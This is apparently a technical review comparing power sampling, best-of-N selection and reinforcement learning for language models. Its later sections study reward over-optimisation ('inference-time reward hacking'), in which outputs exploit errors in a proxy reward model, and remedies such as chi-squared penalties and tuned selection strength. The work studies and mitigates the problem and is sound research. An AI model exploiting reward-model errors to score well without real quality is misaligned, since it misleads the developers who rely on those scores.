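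Karan and Du suggest that this foresight helps with reasoning because it steers the model away from tokens that look likely but lead into many uncertain continuations. But if the three endings after b are three ways of writing the same correct solution, the power distribution lowers the model's chance of being right from 60% to 43%. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that power sampling raised the total probability of correct solutions, but raised the probability of the strongest wrong answer even more, so the correct answer's margin shrank. A user who takes a majority vote over several samples may therefore do worse with power sampling than without it.

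### Reinforcement learning from internal feedback

Reinforcement learning from internal feedback trains a model to be more confident, with no outside reward. Jiao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, its optimum is a power distribution. They measure confidence by the KL divergence of the model's next-token distribution from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, averaged over the L tokens of an answer. Averaged again over the model's own answers, this equals a constant minus H(π)/L, where H(π) is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers. With the usual penalty, training therefore maximises

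−H(π)/L − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Multiplying by L and collecting terms turns this into a constant minus

(Lβ − 1) · KL(π ‖ π_α), where α = Lβ / (Lβ − 1)

If Lβ is above 1, the best possible model is the power distribution with exponent α. For an answer length of 1,000 tokens and β = 0.01, α is only 1.11, and α = 4 requires a β of about 0.0013. If Lβ is 1 or less, the entropy term outweighs the part of the penalty that preserves variety, and the best possible model always gives the single most probable answer.

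The algebra is correct, but it assumes a fixed answer length, and real answers vary widely in length. At β = 0.002, the exponent would be 1.33 for a task with 2,000-token answers and 6 for one with 600-token answers, while the distribution for a task with 400-token answers would collapse to a single text. One training run cannot target all of these distributions unless β changes with answer length.

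Jiao and colleagues also changed the measure of confidence. The original "self-certainty" puts the uniform distribution first in the KL divergence, which can reverse the ranking of two predictions by certainty. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. One prediction gives 99% to a single token and spreads the rest evenly, while another splits nearly all the probability between two tokens and gives each of the others 10⁻¹⁰. The 99% prediction scores higher on the modified measure (10.7 against 10.1), but the two-way split scores much higher on the original (12.2 against 4.6), because the original measure increases as the probabilities of irrelevant tokens shrink. The derivation does not cover training that uses the original measure.

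These two conditions might hold roughly in some applications, but the condition for matching RLHF is much harder to accept. Jiao and colleagues define a human preference distribution, in which each text's probability is proportional to exp(r(x)), and assume that the reference model already equals it. RLHF then has the same optimum as internal feedback if its β equals Lβ − 1. But the assumption means that people choose between two answers in proportion to the model's probabilities for them. If the model gives its tokens an average probability of about 0.8, making an answer 50 tokens longer divides its probability by about 70,000, so people would almost never choose the longer one. Human comparisons would also contain no information that the model lacks, so there would be little reason to collect them.

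*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) uses a simpler construction that avoids the conditions on length. It keeps the KL penalty and uses the log-probability under the frozen reference model as the reward, instead of the confidence of the model being trained. The optimum is then exactly the power distribution for the chosen α.

### The first comparison with reinforcement learning

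Soft best-of-N with weights π_ref(x)^(α−1) would in principle sample from the power distribution, but the weights are far too uneven. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found that at α = 4, the log weights of two 64-token samples typically differ by about 37, which means the weights differ by a factor of roughly 10¹⁶. Soft best-of-N would therefore select the most probable draw almost every time, as plain best-of-N does. The weighted maximum likelihood that Jiao and colleagues propose for internal feedback would have the same problem at this exponent.

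Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which revises one text repeatedly. The program picks a random position in the current text x and regenerates everything after it at temperature 1/α, which gives a new text x′. It switches to x′ with probability

min( 1, [π_ref(x′) / π_ref(x)]^α · q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x) )

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Otherwise it keeps x. Z_α cancels, so the program can compute everything it needs, and after enough revisions the text is a sample from the power distribution. In the two-step example, if the program always regenerates from the start, it accepts every move from one of the b texts to the a text and one in three moves the other way. It then spends 57% of its time on a, as it should.

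Long texts would need an impractical number of revisions, so Karan and Du generate the answer in up to 16 blocks of 192 tokens and attempt ten revisions after each block. On mathematics problems, this generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. They compared the sampler with GRPO models trained on problems from the MATH data set. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, also from MATH, HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct.

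| Model | Test | Ordinary sample | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
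| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on the mathematics used in GRPO training, and beat it on programming. Its outputs also stayed more varied. GRPO's advantage disappeared when each model had several attempts at a problem and needed only one to be right.

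Most of the improvement comes from low temperature, which requires no extra computation. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points. The largest margin over GRPO is 59.8 points, for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval. Low temperature accounts for 37.2 of those points, and another 7.9 arise because GRPO training made the model worse at programming. The scores also depend heavily on prompts and grading. Ordinary sampling from the same Phi model on HumanEval scored 21.3% in this comparison, but the papers on two later samplers report 51.8% and 40.5%.

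### Faster samplers

Metropolis-Hastings is slow because its revisions have to happen one after another. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, instead estimate the missing factor for each candidate continuation by generating several trial endings. Their method takes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary decoding and is up to ten times as fast as Metropolis-Hastings.

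*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo with 64 particles. It proves that, if proposals can depend only on the text so far, temperature 1/α is the only one that makes a particle's weight independent of the token it draws. Each step then multiplies the weight by the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power α, which is large when the model is confident. Particles that pass through stretches of text where the model is uncertain lose weight and tend to disappear.

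On MATH500, Power-SMC took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Metropolis-Hastings took 16 to 28 times as long. Power-SMC was also slightly more accurate than Metropolis-Hastings for all four models. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 71.5%, compared with 70.6% for Metropolis-Hastings and 74.0% for GRPO. Power-SMC is fast because a GPU can extend 64 texts at once, but the GPU still has to generate all 64, so a service with no idle capacity would save much less time.

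Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, keep Metropolis-Hastings but change where it revises. If a solution commits to a strategy in its first 10 tokens and runs to 1,000, a random position falls within those 10 tokens only 1% of the time, so the algorithm mostly rewrites details. They instead choose positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. Regenerating from the largest jumps produced 63% distinct final answers, against 47% from the smallest. In an idealised model of reasoning, they prove that the number of revisions needed grows with the number of decisions rather than the number of tokens.

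The sampler in *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 73.1% with random positions to 79.0%. On the 2026 AIME, a much harder competition, the score rose from 9.5% to 13.1%. The sampler also skips blocks in which the model is never very uncertain, and it ran up to 12.6 times as fast as Metropolis-Hastings in the same software. It only approximates the power distribution, because it omits a correction for choosing positions unevenly. The headline accuracies are also the best of four settings. In a repeat with eight random seeds, accuracy improved on MATH500 but was about level on the other two tests.

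### Whether the samplers reach the power distribution

Talwar and colleagues argue that none of the three main approaches gets close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. In their test of Power-SMC with 64 particles at α = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the finished particles had only six distinct beginnings among them. The log-probabilities of the outputs hardly changed between α = 1.5 and α = 4, although the true power distribution shifts toward more probable texts as α increases. Metropolis-Hastings behaved increasingly like a hill-climbing algorithm as α grew, settling on a probable text and staying there.

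They also tried a much cruder method, which generates several low-temperature answers side by side, periodically keeps the most probable so far, and replaces the rest with copies of them. This reproduced most of the gains. Azizi and colleagues found that Power-SMC beat best-of-64 on all six combinations of model and test they tried, for example by 71.5% to 67.0% with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. The findings are compatible because their best-of-64 chose among independent complete answers, without pruning along the way. The pruning seems to matter more than the exact weights.

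To test whether the power distribution is a useful target, Talwar and colleagues trained a model directly to match it, using the reward described above. The trained model followed changes in α much better than Power-SMC did, but its accuracy gains over low-temperature decoding were noisy and appeared only when the original model was already fairly good at the task. These results suggest that the power distribution, though mathematically natural, is not an especially useful target.

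Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had more success with training. Their model generates 16 candidate answers, a frozen copy of the original model assigns each one a weight as in Power-SMC, and the model trains on the weighted answers by maximum likelihood. A second loss term keeps its next-token probabilities close to those of the original model at temperature 1/α. With one low-temperature answer per problem, the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 2.4 points higher on MATH500 than the published result for power sampling with 64 candidates. In a smaller model, however, training sharpened the next-token probabilities by an exponent of only 1.19 to 2.02, depending on the strength of the second term, while the target exponent was 4. The accuracy gains therefore don't show that the model learned the power distribution.

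This method also beat GRPO by 3.8 points on MATH500 and 5.4 on AIME, without reference answers. But both methods trained for only 300 steps, with two problems per step. In many of GRPO's groups, every sampled answer got the same reward, so GRPO learned nothing from them. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues do not present their method as a replacement for reinforcement learning, and found that using it after GRPO improved the model further.

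### Harder problems and longer training

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares power sampling with much longer reinforcement learning. Its main GRPO run used 460 steps of 128 problems, about 100 times as many problems as the run above. The Metropolis-Hastings sampler used α = 4, 16 blocks and ten revisions per block, and every method could use up to 8,192 tokens per answer. Ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct.

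| Test | Model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
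| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling gained between 2.35 and 3.50 points on MATH500, 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. It did not consistently improve AIME scores. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but reinforcement learning scored higher than power sampling in every row, by about 6 to 14 points.

Karan and Du's results look far more favourable partly because they are measured against a lower baseline. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling closes 87% of the gap between ordinary sampling at temperature 1 and GRPO, but only 61% of the gap between low-temperature decoding and GRPO. Across their three models, power sampling gained 3 to 8 points over low-temperature decoding, similar to the gain Zhang and colleagues found over temperature 0.6. The two studies differ more in their reinforcement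 learning, which put the new GRPO models 10 to 11 points ahead of power sampling on MATH500.

The sampler also had trouble with long answers. On AIME, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% under ordinary sampling to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Once a text starts to repeat, a language model often assigns high probability to further repetition, so a reward based on probability does little to discourage it, and a more accurate sampler would not necessarily fix this.

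Zhang and colleagues then examined where the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from. They let the untrained Qwen3-4B write the answer, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's choice. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, nearly the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing only the trained model's habitual opening word, "Alright", gave 13.2%. Keeping that opening and inserting the untrained model's own most probable token at the later points of disagreement gave 14.7%.

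Most of the gain therefore depends on choices other than the untrained model's most probable one, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning merely sharpens the distribution over each token. This is weaker evidence against sharpening the distribution over whole texts, because in the two-step example the power distribution also gives the less likely first token a higher probability than the alternative, due to what follows it. However, the trained model's AIME answers were about twice as long as the untrained model's (6,504 tokens against 3,248). Extra tokens usually lower a text's total probability, so sharpening over whole texts would not be expected to double their length.

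### What the comparisons test

All these experiments test whether a model's own log-probability can replace the reward in reinforcement learning. They provide little evidence about the shared-target claim that reinforcement learning approximates a tilt by an external reward. The training runs rewarded correct answers, and the corresponding tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), whatever probability the model assigned to it.

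The two tilts can agree or conflict, depending on the problem. Take the four texts with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and suppose exactly one is correct.

| Correct text | Reference model | Power distribution, α = 4 | Tilt toward correct answers, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most probable one | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| One of the others | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

Power sampling would perform much like reinforcement learning on easy problems, where the most probable solution is usually right, even if training did not sharpen the base model's distribution. It would do worse on hard problems even if training reached its reward-tilted target exactly. The results on MATH500 and AIME fit this pattern. They make it unlikely that these samplers can replace reinforcement learning on hard problems, but they don't show what distribution reinforcement learning produces.

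Tests with many attempts don't settle the question either, because no tilt can add solutions that the reference model could never produce. Sharpening and a tilt toward correct answers should therefore give much the same results. With 256 attempts per AIME problem, the untrained Qwen3-4B solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. Some researchers take results like this as evidence for sharpening, because training seems to add no new solutions.

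Comparing probabilities would distinguish the explanations better than comparing accuracy. A researcher could adapt the earlier check for lost variety by plotting log [π(x)/π_ref(x)] for many correct solutions to one problem against log π_ref(x) instead of the reward. The points would lie on a flat line if the distribution were tilted by correctness, and on a line with slope α − 1 if it were a power distribution. Earlier work that Talwar and colleagues cite found that GRPO adds probability mainly to solutions that were already among the most likely under the original model, which suggests that the line would not be flat. A rising line alone would not show that training targets the power distribution, since ordinary gradient updates also reinforce the more common of two equally rewarded answers more strongly.

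## What happens when the reward is wrong

The comparisons so far mostly measure how close each method comes to a chosen target, but coming close is useful only if the reward that defines the target is right. Suppose the reward model in the three-output example is correct about A and B but overrates C, the rare output, which has a measured reward of 0.820 and a true reward of 0. The table shows soft best-of-N at β = 0.25.

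| Distribution | Average measured reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| N = 4 | 0.184 | 0.049 |
| N = 16 | 0.339 | 0.040 |
| N = 64 | 0.432 | 0.033 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.464 | 0.030 |

At first, selection mainly replaces A with B, which is an improvement, but larger batches return the worthless C more often. Drawing more samples removes the sampling error, so the error in the reward takes full effect. By N = 16, the results are worse than with no selection. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

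### How true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model, the proxy, and scored the results with the large one.

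The true reward rose and then fell under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but along different curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they fitted

best-of-N: true reward = d · (a − b · d)
reinforcement learning: true reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak on the first curve, and at about 7.4 times on the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using batches of up to 1,000 and confirmed it on batches of up to 60,000. Larger proxies delayed the decline.

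Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the model and to damage it. The KL divergence counts every change in the output distribution, including changes that don't affect quality. If training makes a model open every answer with a word that the reference model uses 1% of the time, the divergence is at least 4.6, about the same as for best-of-270. But raising the probability of one terrible answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 can produce a divergence of only 0.6. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose or too strict for another. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

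They also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. With the penalty, the model got more proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but no more true reward. This would be expected if the penalty moved the model closer to the tilted distribution, which has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence, and if all the extra reward came from errors in the proxy. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

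Later work found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but did not stop over-optimisation.

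Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

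σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which for best-of-N means drawing about ten times as many samples.

The test of the rule used a true reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The peak true reward grew roughly in line with √log M, which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. The fit was almost identical when best-of-N was replaced with exponential weights on 8,192 samples per prompt, which approximate the tilted distribution. This suggests that the limit comes from the reward data rather than from failures of training.

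The theory explains why gains level off, but is less able to explain why they reverse. The proxy in its proof is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so its average is correct for any policy that uses the same data. Optimising such a proxy too hard wastes effort but doesn't lower the true reward. For true reward to fall, the proxy must have errors that selection can exploit.

### Coverage

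Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much harm such errors can do. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference model's own outputs, which are the outputs developers can easily check. For any other distribution q, define the coverage number

κ = average of q(x)/π_ref(x) over outputs drawn from q

A large κ means that q gives more weight to outputs the reference model rarely produces. For the tilted distribution, κ is 1 + v, where v is the variance that determines how many samples soft best-of-N needs. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average absolute reward error under q is at most √κ · ε.

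In the example with the worthless C, ε is 0.183 and κ is 5.84, so the average error under the tilted distribution is at most 0.443, and its true value is 0.434. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, √κ is 1.6 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 3,000 at β = 0.25. A reward model that looks accurate on ordinary samples can therefore be almost useless under a strong tilt.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that every method of choosing among samples will, in some cases, fall short of a better policy by at least √κ · ε/4, where κ is now calculated for that better policy. If the reference model is right 5% of the time, a policy that is always right has κ = 20. With ε = 0.1, the unavoidable worst-case loss is about 11 percentage points.

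Best-of-N can multiply the probability of any output by at most N, so its κ is at most N and its average reward error at most √N · ε. Suppose the reward model gives its top score to a bad answer that the reference model produces once in 1,000 attempts. Best-of-10 returns that answer 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 63% of the time and best-of-5,000 more than 99% of the time. Drawing too few samples is also costly, because the batch may contain no good answer. The bound on the total shortfall is roughly

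κ/N + √N · ε

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here κ again belongs to the better policy. Even with the ideal N, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3), which is larger than ε when ε is small. Best-of-N avoids this disadvantage when no output is much more common under the better policy than under the reference model.

### A penalty that limits coverage

A KL penalty does not keep κ small. Huang and colleagues replace it with a chi-squared penalty, which equals β · (κ − 1)/2 and so directly limits how much the reward error can grow. The best distribution is then

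π_ref(x) · max{0, (r(x) − λ)/β}

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. The idea comes from earlier work on training by some of the same researchers, who call it pessimism because it avoids relying on high rewards where the reference model provides little evidence.

In the three-output example, the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.25 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.541, 0.263 and 0.197. A KL penalty at β = 0.5 gives C the same probability, but gives A 0.591 and B 0.212. If C is worthless, the average true reward is 0.052 under the chi-squared penalty and 0.044 under the KL penalty, slightly below the reference model's 0.045. The chi-squared penalty's linear rule does better here because it gives more weight to B's small but real advantage over A. If B were the overrated output instead, the KL penalty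 would do slightly better. The chi-squared penalty also doesn't protect against a bad choice of β, since it returns C every time when β is below about 0.033.

To sample from this distribution, the program draws N outputs and uses their rewards to estimate λ. It then draws a second set, accepts each output with probability proportional to max{0, r(x) − λ}, and returns the first one accepted. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this method multiplies any output's probability by at most about 11, which makes rejection sampling practical, whereas the exponential tilt can multiply it by up to 22,000. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the shortfall for any fixed β that holds however large N becomes. With the best β, the shortfall is proportional to √κ · ε, which matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant. They also cite a proof that the KL-tilted distribution can miss this guarantee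 whatever β is.

Finding the best β requires knowing both κ and ε, which developers usually don't know. Huang and colleagues chose the best β for their method, then compared the method with best-of-8,192. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, on two sets of math problems. It lists the reward models from smallest to largest.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
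|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The pessimistic method helps most clearly with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N gave worse answers than no selection. Many of the other differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method because it was tuned and N was not, and a smaller N might have avoided much of the damage. Huang and colleagues suggest that best-of-N suits tasks where answers are only right or wrong, because a perfect policy then gives every correct answer a probability higher than the reference model's by the same factor. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) looks for a compromise between optimistic best-of-N and the pessimistic method.

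### Choosing how hard to select

Another remedy is to keep the selection method but stop strengthening it before the true reward falls. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as selection grows stronger. If so, a developer can search for the peak efficiently.

The theorem is too broad as stated, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers whose proxy scores are between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then 0.31 at N = 1, 0.42 at N = 3, 0.18 at N = 15 and 0.63 at N = 100, so it rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-N, the theorem's conclusion does hold when true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

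The tuning method HedgeTune looks for the strength at which a small increase no longer changes the average true reward. For an exponential tilt, proxy score and true reward are uncorrelated among the outputs sampled at that strength. Below it, favoring higher proxy scores more strongly still raises the average true reward. HedgeTune needs true rewards for a calibration sample, perhaps from people or a more expensive model.

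Khalaf and colleagues compared tuned soft best-of-N with plain best-of-N on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy that ranked the top 5% in the wrong order but was otherwise correct. From about 50 samples upward, the tuned version achieved about 10% more true reward. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences with 25% of the labels wrong. Tuning kept the true reward at its peak. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best choice was to ignore it.

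They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number n from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and then runs best-of-(n + 1). If x is the proxy score's percentile, as a number between 0 and 1, averaging over the possible batch sizes gives the density

(μx + 1) · exp(μ(x − 1))

Apart from the first factor, this is an exponential tilt with β = 1/μ. At the same average percentile, its KL divergence from the reference model exceeds the tilt's by at most 0.007. Plain best-of-4 is within 0.02 of the tilt's KL divergence, so the improvement is small. This tilt is also by reward percentile, so it differs from the RLHF target unless the rewards are spread evenly. Being close to a tilt does not protect against a bad reward, and Best-of-Poisson over-optimised much as best-of-N did.

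Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, published in May, add a second setting. They combine the power distribution with the reward tilt:

π_ref(x)^α · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

An α above 1 favours outputs that are likely under the reference model, which can counteract reward errors on rare outputs. In the three-output example at β = 0.25, raising α from 1 to 2 cuts the probability of the worthless C from 53% to 9%. But it also makes B rarer, so the average true reward stays at 0.030. Neither α nor β has a safe default value, and Wang and colleagues fit both to a few hundred questions with known answers.

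They tested the method on multiple-choice science questions, using an artificial reward model as the proxy so that they could control its accuracy. The vision-language model alone scored 63.4%, or 66.1% when it always chose its most probable answer. As the proxy became less accurate, the tuned combination's score fell to about this level but didn't keep falling with the proxy's accuracy. When the proxy's accuracy was below 40%, the combination did better with a negative 1/β, because an answer the proxy favoured was then probably wrong. HedgeTune, which corresponds to fixing α at 1 and not allowing negative 1/β, ignored the proxy in this range.

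An extension of the formula, tested on GSM8K, combined the probabilities that four language models gave to each answer. Sampling with tuned weights raised Gemma-3-1B's accuracy from 43.7% to 60.1%, compared with 59.4% for the best version of best-of-N. Always taking the highest-scoring candidate instead of sampling did best, at 62.8%. When the strongest of the four models wrote the answers, the method had no advantage over best-of-N.

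### When the tilted distribution does not exist

Tuning β requires a tilted distribution at each β, which may not exist if rewards have no upper limit. Rewards are heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−ct). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero.

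One such policy raises the total probability of all outputs with rewards above a high threshold t from p to c/t. These outputs then add at least c to the average reward, however small p was. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/p), which goes to zero as t grows if the reward has a heavy tail.

Suppose that the probability of a reward above t is t⁻³ for every t above 1, and set c = 10.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | Increase in average reward | KL divergence | κ |
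|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

In the second row, a user would see a changed answer only once in 100,000 attempts, yet the average reward is 15 higher. If the extreme rewards are errors, almost nothing has improved. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The problem shows up in the coverage number κ but not in the KL divergence.

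If the reward has a heavy tail, the normalising constant Z, which is the average of exp(r/β), is infinite for every β, so no tilted distribution exists. The penalised reward J has no maximum either, because a policy can increase its average reward without limit while keeping the penalty close to zero. With an exponential tail, the tilted distribution exists only if β is large enough. For example, if the probability of a reward above t is exp(−t), it exists only when β is above 1. Soft best-of-N still returns an answer when Z is infinite, but it no longer approaches a fixed distribution as N grows. Instead, the probability of each particular output goes to zero and the method returns increasingly extreme outputs.

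Best-of-N always has a well-defined distribution, and its KL divergence stays below log N whatever the rewards are. An erroneous output can become at most N times as common as before, which limits the damage but doesn't guarantee any benefit. Kwa and colleagues also study selecting outputs whose measured reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true quality of the selected outputs approaches that of unselected outputs as the threshold rises, because outputs pass a high threshold mainly through large errors.

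Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a higher-order Rényi divergence. With order 2, the optimum has the same linear form as under the chi-squared penalty and exists whenever the reward has finite variance, as in the example above. For a wide class of heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the measured reward, though this does not ensure that the true reward improves.

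It is unclear how often real reward models have heavy tails. A model with a limited answer length has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards have a maximum, but they could behave like a heavy-tailed distribution up to that point. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found roughly bell-shaped rewards on sampled text, with one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026 and produce a KL divergence of 13.35, whereas in the catastrophic case the reward rises a lot with little divergence.

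If tails are light and errors are independent of quality, stronger optimisation should keep improving true reward. For example, when quality and error both follow bell curves with equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy is an increase in quality. Kwa and colleagues therefore think that the decline in the 2022 experiments came from errors that depend on quality. A reward model might score longer answers higher, which is right for ordinary answers, but then favour answers so long that they are worse. Bounding the reward would not fix this, and it can discard useful information where extreme outcomes are real, as with a trading program's profits.

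### Which remedies carry over

The chi-squared penalty has the best evidence of working in more than one setting. It was first used in training, and Huang and colleagues later obtained the same kind of guarantee by sampling. Zhang and colleagues used the related Rényi penalties to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with GRPO. When they artificially made the training rewards heavy-tailed, higher-order penalties kept proxy and true reward more closely aligned than a KL penalty did. The result was similar under attacks that exploited weaknesses in the reward model. Neither test shows how much the penalty helps with ordinary reward errors.

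More preference data should help every method that uses the same reward model. Aouad and colleagues confirmed this for best-of-N and for reweighted samples, but left trained policies for future work. A tuned selection strength is harder to transfer. A developer could find the best β with soft best-of-N and then train at that β. This would be right if training reached the tilted distribution, but the different curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning suggest that it often does not, so the developer would still have to check true quality during training. The log N limit also does not apply to training.

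None of these studies tested diffusion models. In principle, sequential Monte Carlo could sample images from the chi-squared target, because the algorithm works with any non-negative final weight, but it would first have to estimate λ for each prompt. Guidance would need a different gradient at every noise level, based on the average of max{0, r − λ} instead of exp(r/β). These changes would not fix the distortions caused by overly strong classifier-free guidance, which does not sample from its target distribution even when the reward is exact.
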